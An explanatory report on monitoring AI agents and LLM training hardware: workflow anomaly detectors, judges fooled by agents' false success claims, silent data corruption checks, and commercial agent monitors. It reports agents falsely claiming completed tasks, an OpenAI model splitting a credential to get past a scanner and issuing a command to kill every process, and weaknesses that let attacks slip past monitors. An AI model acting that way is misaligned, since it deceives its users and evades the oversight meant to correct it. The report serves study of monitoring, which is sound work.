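CURA monitors one agent, and StepShield's judge checks only a few steps at a time. In many newer systems, a planning agent delegates work to several others, and a bad instruction can pass between them even when each step looks reasonable. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the pattern of the whole workflow for signs of trouble.

The Skynet monitor represents a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a message, and each link records how steps relate, such as one agent delegating work to another or using its output. Two neural networks turn the graph into numbers. One encodes what the steps are, including the agent's role and the tool, and the other encodes only how they connect.

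Skynet trains only on normal workflows. For each one, the software makes harmless variants, for instance by reordering steps that don't depend on each other. It also makes slightly broken variants, in which an agent acts outside its role, a result comes from an unexpected source, a handover is missing or a retry loop runs too long. The networks learn to place the harmless variants close to the original and the broken ones far away. The software then groups the normal workflows into 150 clusters, since normal work takes many forms. A new workflow's score is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre.

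The researchers trained Skynet on 4,494 normal workflows and tested it on 562 others and on 808 anomalous ones from three public collections:

| Anomalous workflows | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, safety tests | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench, ordinary errors | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench, attacks and failures of many kinds | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

Skynet raised false alarms on five of the 562 normal workflows, a rate of 0.89%. Because that count is so small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. Skynet's detection rate was lowest for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads (74%) and for failures that arise within the agent itself (76%). Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that these workflows look the most like normal ones.

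The perfect scores are suspect because all the normal workflows came from one collection and all the anomalous ones from others, so a detector could do well by recognising the collection. When the researchers tested several rival methods, they removed the raw text and adjusted for the size of the graphs, but collections can also differ in their tools, roles and ways of recording a step. One rival, GUARDIAN, also caught every anomaly in the first two collections, with even fewer false alarms, but only 18% in ATBench. That pattern would make sense if the first two collections were easy to tell apart from the normal data for reasons unrelated to errors or attacks. A more convincing test would compare successful and failed workflows by the same agents on the same tasks.

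Skynet is fast enough to run after every step. It took an average of 5 milliseconds to compute a score at step 1, 105 at step 20 and 49 at step 80, and at step 20 one calculation in twenty took more than about 570 milliseconds. But a monitor that computes scores quickly can still raise its first alarm only at the last step, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues do not report at which step the score first crossed the threshold, or how long before any harm.

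Running the monitor after every step may also change its false-alarm rate. The researchers set the threshold using one score for each completed workflow. A monitor that checks a workflow 20 times has 20 chances to raise a false alarm, and a half-finished workflow may look odd because its handovers are still open. Training included some partial workflows, which should help, but the researchers don't report a false-alarm rate for whole runs with repeated checks.

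### Do the monitor and the agent fail together?

A monitor is most useful when it catches failures that the agent doesn't report. CURA did well by that standard, catching 30 of the desktop agent's 71 failures, none of which the agent reported. The 41 it missed tended to be cases where the agent wrongly treated the task as finished. An agent that makes this error stops early, expresses no doubt and claims success, so the error both produces the false report and removes the behaviour that would have triggered the alarm.

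A second monitor that relies on behaviour would therefore add less than expected from its recall. Suppose that 60 of 100 failures are long struggles and 40 are quick and quiet. Two monitors each catch 70% of the struggles and none of the quiet failures, so each has a recall of 42%. Together they can catch at most 60 failures, and they will catch about 55 if their misses are independent among the struggles. They would catch 66 if their misses were independent across all 100 failures.

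Using a language model as the monitor also makes the alarm depend on the agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete, and agents write these messages when they falsely claim success. In AppWorld, agents sometimes read data without changing anything and then claimed to have finished. The judges also took longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. Simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled AppWorld examples reliably detected false success on that benchmark.

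A check is less likely to repeat an agent's mistake if its evidence doesn't depend on what the agent believes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* compares an agent's claims with the record of its tool calls, so a claim to have run a test is false if the record contains no such test. Similarly, a database can show whether an order exists, whatever the agent wrote in its closing message. These checks would catch some of the quick and quiet failures, but often only at the end of the run, which is soon enough to stop a user from relying on the result but too late to prevent the agent's actions. They would not have helped with the document whose style the agent misunderstood, because the agent had made every edit it reported. Finding that error requires comparing the agent's plan with what the user wanted, preferably before the first edit.

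## Hardware errors: injected faults and measurements on large fleets

Most of the evidence on silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without any error signal, comes from training large language models. During training, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one model for weeks, and each result feeds into the next.

### Why error-correcting memory misses these errors

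Data centres protect memory with error-correcting codes. The memory stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data, which usually allow it to correct one flipped bit and detect two, but the codes can fail when three or more flip. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that such a code also cannot detect an error made during computation. If a faulty circuit multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, the memory stores 54 with matching check bits, so the code finds no error. An Amazon study, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, adds that some parts of the hardware have no protection from silent corruption.

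### What planted errors do to training

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An optimiser then makes the changes. Engineers watch the loss because a sudden rise suggests that something has gone wrong.

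In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the loss reflects hardware errors. They trained two small models, with 124 and 135 million parameters, and injected faults into one component at a time. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers that the component produced. They compared the loss with that of fault-free runs, both at its worst point and at the end of training.

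Faults in most parts of the forward pass caused visible but temporary spikes in the loss. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did some of the most lasting damage. Faults in the normalisation steps, which rescale activations, caused both visible spikes and lasting damage.

Queries and keys belong to attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word matters for the current one. The model compares the current word's query with the earlier words' keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the words' values. Suppose two words have values of 4 and 6 and the correct weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 4.2. If a corrupted key swaps the weights, the average is 5.8. This is an ordinary number, but it comes mostly from the wrong word, and the model learns from it. A fault that turns the value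 6 into 6 million is easy to notice because it produces a huge output.

An operator who investigates only the largest spikes will therefore tend to find faults whose effects would have faded anyway. But lasting damage may be small. Xia and colleagues compared the final difference with the variation between repeated fault-free runs, which was less than 0.0005. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, changing the random starting values changed the loss by about 0.006. A fault could have a lasting effect by Xia and colleagues' standard and still matter less than the choice of starting values.

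Altenbernd and colleagues simulated intermittent faults on a single GPU by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than those in the forward pass because they directly corrupt the parameter updates. The effect also depended on how often faults occurred. For one backward-pass fault in the smallest model, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 when the fault occurred in one step in a thousand, the same as without faults. It was 4.33 when the fault occurred in one step in a hundred, 4.77 in one in ten and 7.38 in every step.

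Training software usually limits the length of the gradient, but this standard safeguard can make a severe fault worse. If the length exceeds a limit $\tau$, the software multiplies the gradient by $\tau$ divided by the length. If a fault makes the length infinite, this factor is zero and the whole gradient becomes zero. In a large run, one faulty GPU could cancel the work of thousands of healthy ones for that step, although Altenbernd and colleagues tested only one GPU.

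### Doing the calculation twice

Since corrupted queries and keys are hard to detect later, TrainSDC checks them directly by computing them twice. To avoid storing two full sets of numbers, it reduces each set to a short fingerprint using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 combine to 1101. If a fault turns 0110 into 0100, the result is 1111, so the fingerprints no longer match. Two errors in the same bit position could cancel out, so a second fingerprint also depends on each number's place in the list. If either fingerprint differs between the two computations, the software discards the gradients and repeats the step before changing any parameters.

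This check caught every fault injected directly into the queries and keys. However, Xia and colleagues injected only transient faults, which affect a calculation once but not when it is repeated. A GPU that always makes the same mistake would produce matching fingerprints, so the check would miss the error.

Some double-checking costs very little, because training already repeats much of the forward pass. To save memory, the software often throws away intermediate results and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *SpareTrain*, use this repetition as a check. So does AEGIS, a monitor that Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* and that the technology company ByteDance runs on its own training jobs. (Alibaba Cloud's Aegis, which Dong, Qian and colleagues describe in *Evolution of Aegis*, is a separate system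 for diagnosing faults.)

### Comparing each worker with its peers

A large training run usually copies the model to many workers, which process different text with the same parameters. They should behave alike, so a monitor can compare each worker with the others. TrainSDC does this with the gain, which is the logarithm of the typical size of a signal after part of a layer divided by its size before. In simplified form, the score of worker $r$ is

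$$z_r = \frac{|g_r - \operatorname{median}_{j \neq r}\, g_j|}{s}$$

where $g_r$ is the worker's gain and $s$ is the normal spread of such differences, estimated from recent steps.

Suppose seven of eight workers have gains near 0.10, meaning that the signal grows by about 11%, while the eighth has a gain of 0.45, or growth of 57%. If the normal spread is 0.015, the eighth worker's gain is $0.35/0.015$, or about 23 spreads, from the median of its peers. In the experiments, the minimum score for an alarm ranged from about 10 to 25 spreads, depending on the part of the model.

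Using the median keeps the faulty worker from distorting the comparison. For each healthy worker, the other seven include the faulty one, but their median is still about 0.10. Their mean is 0.15, so using the mean would make every healthy worker appear more than three spreads from normal. The comparison also cancels out changes that all workers share, such as gradual growth in the activations during training, so it cannot detect an error that affects all workers equally.

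Xia and colleagues tested the two checks together on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which have roughly 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. These are the shares of forward-pass faults that raised an alarm:

| Numbers corrupted per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The largest group of missed faults was in the attention weights, which the model computes from the queries and keys immediately after the fingerprint check. Corrupting more numbers there did not make the faults easier to detect.

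One false alarm occurred in 1,628 fault-free steps. At ten seconds per step, that rate would produce about 37 false alarms a week, probably far more than the number of real faults. This low precision is tolerable because each false alarm requires repeating only one step. But the alarm depends on the highest score among all workers, and the experiments used only six. A run with thousands of workers would have many more chances of a false alarm and need new thresholds.

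### Making errors smaller instead of finding them

The protected models ended up almost identical to fault-free ones, even though the checks missed more than half of the smallest faults. This was mostly because of a third measure, which does not detect faults.

In the 16-bit format common in training, flipping one particular exponent bit multiplies a number by 65,536 if the bit was 0 and divides it by 65,536 if it was 1. Gradients are usually small, so this bit is often 0. For example, a fault could turn a gradient of $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, into $2^{-4}$, or 0.0625. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass, so the same gradient becomes $2^{-5}$ and the bit becomes 1. The fault now shrinks the number to $2^{-21}$. The software then divides all gradients by $2^{15}$ to undo the scaling, which leaves this one practically zero. Losing one small gradient does much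 less harm than making it 65,536 times too large.

The researchers also tested each measure alone on Llama, with 10 corrupted numbers per fault. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text:

| Protection | Rise in perplexity over a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| None | 4.04 |
| Fingerprints of queries and keys | 4.00 |
| Comparison with peers | 3.37 |
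| Rescaled gradients | 0.07 |

When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, rescaling alone was not enough, because some numbers became infinite. All three measures together limited the rise in perplexity to 0.17. Detection therefore helped mainly against massive faults, at least in this mixture of forward and backward faults.

The full system slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen. Altenbernd and colleagues reported a slowdown of about 1% for their detector, which repeats a step if the parameters suddenly change by an unusual amount. With it, the loss returned to the fault-free level for all three of their model sizes. When Xia and colleagues tested this detector, it slowed training by 11–12% and still left Llama's perplexity 2.49 too high with 10 corrupted numbers per fault. Xia and colleagues' version may have been less efficient, and they injected different faults. Neither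 group injected new faults while a step was being repeated, so the repeated step was certain to be fault-free.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Real defects may behave differently from injected ones. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine, ran the same training task on both, and fixed the order of all calculations so that any difference between the two had to come from the hardware.

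Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst machine, an average of nearly 3% of the numbers from the attention component were wrong, while three machines showed no errors in this test. The errors came in bursts. Their effect on the gradient was small, at most 5.1% of its size in any step.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on the faulty machines, the loss was nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. The drift was not necessarily harmful. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions. Most of the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently.

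One unhealthy machine trained a model that scored zero on CosmosQA, a reading task, after the loss spiked near the end of training. The healthy machine's model reached 90.8% accuracy. The unhealthy machine still produced normal models for mathematics and science questions, so a successful job on a machine is weak evidence that the next job will succeed.

The researchers chose machines that had failed tests, so this experiment can't show how common such machines are. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty machine, whereas in a large run the gradients from healthy workers would dilute the error. On the other hand, the frequent comparisons slowed the machines down, which seems to have made errors rarer.

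### How often large training runs fail

Silent corruption causes only a small share of the interruptions in large runs. Meta's 2024 figures for training Llama 3, which Herault reproduces in *Partial Detectors*, show 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every three hours. Meta attributed only six of them to silent corruption. Faulty GPUs caused 148, the GPUs' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. *Minder*, a more recent paper by Deng, Shi and colleagues at ByteDance and elsewhere, reports that a training task has two faults a day on average and that these can halt it for hours.

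But counts of interruptions leave out corruption that doesn't stop a job. Lei and colleagues ran AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. Google had earlier estimated one every week or two when training its Gemini models. The companies use different chips and count differently, so the close match may be partly luck, but both figures suggest that operators should expect repeated silent corruption during a run of several months.

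The rate fell as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, with 13 of the 18 incidents occurring in the first half of the deployment. However, GPUs that work at first may develop faults later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined 23 defective GPUs. Only about a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. Once a GPU began to make silent errors, its error rate typically rose. Zheng and colleagues attribute this rise to ageing circuits, so testing GPUs on delivery cannot replace later monitoring.

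### Finding one GPU among thousands

A defective GPU often passes a test because its errors depend on the exact operation and the size of the numbers. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one such GPU, and only one run went visibly wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs started from the same saved state. The loss spiked in at least six of them, with some spikes at completely different steps. Engineers tend to blame software first, and Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often lose days or weeks as a result.

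Zheng and colleagues also found no link between calculation errors and a GPU's memory-error counts, temperatures or clock speeds, so an operator has to check the calculations directly.

AEGIS first looks for suspicious results and then verifies them. One of its tests sums the entries of a matrix product in two ways and compares the totals. For example, multiplying the row (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) gives (17, 14), which adds up to 31. Summing each row of the matrix first gives 5 and 7, and $2 \times 5 + 3 \times 7$ is also 31. If a faulty GPU returns (17, 15), the first total is 32 and the two disagree.

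Ma and colleagues had found such checksums unreliable. One reason may be that rounding to 16 bits makes the two sums differ even on healthy hardware. AEGIS instead adds up the more precise 32-bit values that GPUs use internally before rounding. In a test with planted errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of rounded results to detect them comparably well. Altenbernd and colleagues offer another explanation, that the faults on Ma's machines were outside the matrix multiplication units. If so, more precise sums would not have helped.

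When a test suggests an error, AEGIS repeats the calculation or compares fingerprints while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports the error only if this check confirms it. Running the checksum tests on only a sample of calculations helped limit the slowdown in training to 0.86%. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover, though Lei and colleagues can't rule out further misses.

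Another approach is to wait for a visible problem and then replay the work. According to Lei and colleagues, the system introduced in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) divides the machines into groups in two different ways. With 36 machines in a six-by-six grid, replaying the work on each row and each column takes 12 group tests, and the faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross. This works only if the error recurs in both the row test and the column test.

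SDCHunter, the system of Zheng and colleagues, also replays the original work, because artificial tests often fail to trigger the defect. It proceeds in four steps:

- It divides the workers into two halves and gives both the same data, starting from a saved state.
- It compares fingerprints of the results that pass between stages of the model, and so finds the group of workers that disagrees.
- It removes that group, and training resumes on the remaining machines.
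- It compares every intermediate result in the suspicious group with a healthy group's until it finds the first difference, which identifies the GPU.

Training resumes within an hour, and identifying the GPU takes less than another hour, down from several days. For the comparison to work, healthy machines must produce exactly the same bits, so ByteDance fixes the order of calculations in normal training too. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

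Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPUs with confirmed defects. Standard hardware tools detected 30% of them, monitoring the loss and gradient size detected 25%, and a method based on signs of software failure detected 17.5%. SDCHunter detected all of them, but this result is partly circular because SDCHunter had helped to find the defective GPUs. Its 91% detection rate on injected faults is more informative, but it applies only once someone has noticed a problem, because SDCHunter starts only after an abnormal signal.

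### Warnings before a confirmed fault

AEGIS also warns about results that look odd but have not passed its verification. At the end of each step, it compares the checksum errors of workers doing the same operation. It warns when one worker's error is far above the 90th percentile, for example a million times higher.

ByteDance received 21 such warnings:

| What engineers found | Warnings |
|---|---|
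| GPUs with reproducible faults | 11 |
| One highly suspicious GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce | 6 |
| Different GPUs early in training, probably false alarms | 3 |
| No explanation given | 1 |

Precision was therefore 52% if only reproducible faults count, or 81% if the suspicious GPU was defective. In at least one case, the warning came before AEGIS confirmed an error on the same machine. Lei and colleagues don't report how long before, so the evidence doesn't establish a useful lead time. They also don't report how many faulty GPUs triggered no warning.

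Responding to a warning can take little effort, since an operator can swap out one GPU and test it separately. But passing the test doesn't prove that the GPU is healthy. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, and the same fault returned a month later.

In experiments with injected faults by Zheng and colleagues, monitoring the loss caught 16% of faults, on average 127 steps after they occurred, whereas SDCHunter needed three steps. By the time the loss changes, the latest saved copy of the model may already contain the damage.

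Some machines give correct results but slow down, which delays every machine that has to wait for them. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports that even small slowdowns add up over runs of several months. The usual health checks often miss these slowdowns because they mainly test whether a machine works correctly. *GUARD* therefore combines performance monitoring during training with separate tests of each machine.

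### Where planted and real faults agree

The loss is a poor indicator of hardware faults, both injected and real. Monitoring it caught 16% of injected faults. Among real faults, monitoring the loss and the gradient caught 25% in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and three of the 18 incidents (17%) in the study by Lei and colleagues caused a visible failure. Both sets of real faults come from ByteDance and may overlap, so they are not fully independent.

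Injected and real faults differ in how long they last. TrainSDC assumes a transient fault on a healthy processor, but Lei and colleagues traced all their confirmed hardware incidents to lasting defects in particular GPUs, which produced intermittent errors. Repeating a step on the same GPU will often give the right answer, as TrainSDC requires, but the GPU will keep making occasional errors until someone removes it. A few GPUs err every time on certain tasks, so repeating the step on them could repeat the error.

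Injected faults may also differ from real ones in location. Altenbernd and colleagues injected all their faults into 16-bit matrix multiplications. Zheng and colleagues closely tested four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication, and all four worked correctly with 16-bit numbers but failed with other formats. Lei and colleagues did trace one fault to the 16-bit matrix unit of a single GPU, but injecting faults only there would miss many real ones, including a memory error they found in which one bit had flipped and the error-correcting code had not reacted.

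Injected faults can't be used to estimate how common hardware errors are, since researchers usually inject them far more often than they occur in real hardware. Fleet data undercount errors because they include only those that a check exposed. Nobody has yet confirmed TrainSDC's finding about queries and keys with faults in production hardware, or on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

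### Models that serve users

Most evidence on how hardware errors affect deployed models comes from deliberately injected faults. Altenbernd and colleagues cite research in which random bit flips significantly degraded language models' answers, and larger models were no more resilient than smaller ones. Without a measured rate of such errors in service, an operator can't tell how many bad answers come from faulty hardware rather than from software faults or the model's own mistakes.

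Errors are also harder to detect without extra computation when a model is answering users. The model has no backward pass, so it doesn't recompute its intermediate results, and there is no training loss to monitor. An operator could send a sample of requests to two machines and compare the results, but this works only if healthy machines give exactly the same answer to the same request. It also requires running each sampled request twice.

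## Monitors in daily use: operators' accounts and surveys

Operators of AI agents face the same trade-off as operators who rerun chatbot requests on a second machine, because every extra check takes computation. If a capable language model read every session (one user's exchange with an agent and all the resulting tool calls), then at thousands of sessions a day it could use nearly as much computation as the agents themselves. Several companies therefore screen all sessions with a method that needs little computation and use the language model only for those that look odd.

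### A cheap screen and an expensive reader

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to apply for access. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first scan the logs for outliers. A language model then reads each flagged session, gives a verdict and explains it in plain words. If a case needs closer study, the system also examines the individual tool calls and their parameters.

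Using the language model only on sessions the scan flags can save a lot of compute. Suppose the scan uses one unit of compute per session, the language model uses 200, and the scan flags 1% of sessions. Checking 10,000 sessions then takes 30,000 units, compared with 2 million if the language model read them all.

But the scan also limits recall, because the language model reviews only the sessions the scan flags. If the scan flags 70% of harmful sessions and the language model detects 90% of those, the system catches 63%. A perfect language model would raise that only to 70%. The harmful sessions the scan misses are likely to be those in which the harm looks routine, such as a document forwarded to the wrong person.

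Google Cloud's documentation gives no recall, false-alarm rate or precision for any of this, so customers can't tell how well detection can work at best. A Google engineer told Pogorelec that customers will be able to write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic. This would show how many false alarms a new detector raises, but it would measure recall only if the past traffic contained enough known harmful sessions, which few companies will have.

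The product also covers only agents that developers built with Google's own toolkit and run on Google's platform, with complete prompts and responses in the logs. Agents that don't meet these requirements never appear in the list of monitored agents, so a security team that treats the list as an inventory will overlook them. Agents on the list get no analysis until someone switches it on.

### The agent that reads out the catalogue

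In an example from Google, described by Pogorelec, an agent has a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the tool repeatedly, first with an offset (the position in the list to start from) of 0, then 100, and so on, until the user has the whole catalogue.

The statistical scan flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. A filter for errors or forbidden commands would miss it, since every call may succeed without breaking an explicit rule. The language model then reads the full exchange and identifies the pattern as systematic scraping, or bulk copying of data. The finding is "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It comes with recommendations to limit or block the tool for that user, restrict bulk access and set an alert for large offsets.

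The 95% score would be informative if about 95 of every 100 findings with that score were correct, but the documentation contains no such check. The user in the example might be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee doing the yearly stocktake. Both would produce the same series of calls, so a correct verdict depends on who the user is and what the company allows. An authorisation check would settle that before any data left the system, without an anomaly detector, but the detector is useful here because nobody had thought to write the rule.

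### Findings that arrive after the action

Google's system analyses sessions outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down or hold actions until a verdict is ready. PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* reported that the product flags unusual reasoning "in real time", whereas Google Cloud calls it "near real-time" and gives no figure for the delay. Developers can add code that retrieves the findings and, when severity and probability exceed chosen thresholds, blocks later tool calls or halts a later turn of the conversation.

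A warning helps more when the harm builds up gradually. If the inventory agent makes two calls a second and the warning takes a minute to arrive, 12,000 items are lost before anything can stop the agent, but about three quarters of a 50,000-item catalogue can still be saved. If an agent deletes a database with a single call, the warning comes too late to prevent the deletion and can serve only as a record of it.

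### Whose past defines normal

A scan usually builds its model of normal activity from the agent's own history. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, the documentation of a rival product, says the software computes each agent's normal ranges from its last 30 days of activity. That period is too short to cover quarterly or annual work, so such work still raises alerts. A slow decline also becomes part of the normal range.

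Some agents have no history. A software company's security chief, cited by Help Net Security, gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created that agent for a single job.

Sampling is another way to save money. Databricks' *How do we detect anomalous or malicious agent behavior in production?* describes language-model judges that score live sessions at a sampling rate the customer chooses. At a rate of 10%, a fault that affects every session soon shows up, but a theft confined to one session has a 90% chance of going unscored.

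### One company's counts

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published some figures for a monitor it uses internally and plans to sell. A small model screens each trajectory, and a stronger one reassesses the suspicious ones with additional context, such as the user's role and permissions.

Snowflake first ran the monitor for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The monitor initially found potentially risky activity by every one of these staff, but issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. This is good evidence that context suppresses false alarms. It doesn't show that the monitor would catch a team member who misused that authorisation, because Snowflake doesn't describe planting any such case.

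In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, the monitor flagged three people. One flag was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by development work that resembled a search for machines on a network. With only three flags, the monitor's precision could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. Snowflake doesn't report when the alarm came in the real case, so the trial is evidence that the monitor can detect an incident but doesn't show how early.

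The monitor now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. If each flag took an hour to investigate, the work would still occupy four or five people full time.

A low flag rate doesn't show how many harmful trajectories the monitor missed. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged trajectories and find nothing wrong. They can then be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of unflagged trajectories are harmful, but that still allows for 54 a day, more than the monitor flags. In its trials, Snowflake had three language models review every trajectory, and people decided the cases on which the models disagreed. This was a serious attempt to find misses, but a case that all three models misjudged in the same way would never have reached a person, and Snowflake doesn't report how many misses the review found.

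### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

AI developers also run agents on their own systems, often with newer models than their customers have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company used a model internally that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not captured. Among other things, it split a login credential into fragments to get past a scanner.

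Many existing controls checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and decides whether the model may continue.

The pause gives this design an advantage over Google's, since the agent can do no further damage while someone investigates. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, because legitimate work stops. OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt less often. The person who set the task makes the decision, and they know best what the agent was supposed to do but also want the task finished.

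OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way during the replay. The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the low-severity cases was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. An operator interested in prevention would want to rate the attempt as well as the outcome.

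OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. That is reassuring if the monitor would have detected one, but the replay test measured its ability to do so only roughly.

In the split-credential case, the model stated in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner, so a monitor could detect this just by reading the reasoning. OpenAI reports that its newest model's written reasoning has become less reliable for monitoring. Monitors will therefore have to rely more on the model's actions, from which its purpose is harder to recognise.

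### What monitoring costs

Monitoring is expensive even for the largest developers. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. In a plan for monitoring its internal agents, Google DeepMind predicts "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee them, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

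Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose AI agents check new clients' identities, credit histories and compliance risks. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, storing and processing the records becomes impractical. They recommend recording less, with closer monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings.

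This advice conflicts with what the monitors need. Google's product requires the full text of prompts and responses, and investigators can't reconstruct steps that weren't recorded. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network engineers, who may log one data packet in a thousand. That works for measuring traffic, but the harm in an agent session may come from a single tool call, which sampling could miss. They also propose logging in more detail where the stakes are higher, which seems safer than thinning the logs everywhere. Complete logs also create a privacy risk, because they can hold a second copy of everything customers told the agent. Snowflake removes access keys and user identities from the records before analysis.

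Computing overhead has fallen more than any other burden of monitoring. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, once added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough check only on what the light one flags. An agent's trajectory can be far longer than a single answer, so the overhead of monitoring agents may not fall as far.

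The burden of human review is harder to reduce. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, analysts in security centres already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of these analysts experience burnout. Reviewing an alert about the bank's agent can also require knowledge of lending as well as security, because someone has to decide whether the agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

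Several companies each hold part of the bank's records and don't share them, so Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format that lists the model, tools and data involved in each session. Snowflake describes a partial remedy from OpenAI called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's software reviews a customer's sessions for safety without OpenAI keeping the content, and the customer investigates the alerts. This would combine the developer's knowledge of its model with the customer's knowledge of who had permission to do what.

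### What security teams say about themselves

Surveys give some idea of how common these difficulties are. The survey most directly about normal behaviour is from Abnormal AI, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour. Another is from ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security specialists, which sells training and certification and has less reason to want a particular answer about monitors. Three other surveys by vendors appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, in ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* (2026) and in a press release from IRONSCALES.

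| Survey | Sponsor's business | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal AI | Behavioural security software | 525 security professionals in organisations with over 1,000 employees | 46% "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents |
| ISACA | Membership, training and certification | Over 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security, privacy and new technology | 56% do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident |
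| Splunk, in Infosecurity Magazine | Monitoring software | 2,050 IT operations staff and engineers | 38% have no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring |
| Salt Security, in ITmedia | Security for software interfaces | Professionals from over 380 organisations | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that starts to behave unexpectedly |
| IRONSCALES | Email security | 501 US IT and security professionals in organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees | 77% had an AI agent or tool act on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content within a year |

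Abnormal AI's headline figure covers only one end of the scale. Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, which leaves only about one in seven in between. That is a strange distribution for a skill that most organisations are presumably still learning. Some respondents may have based their rating on a product they had bought, and others on not having one.

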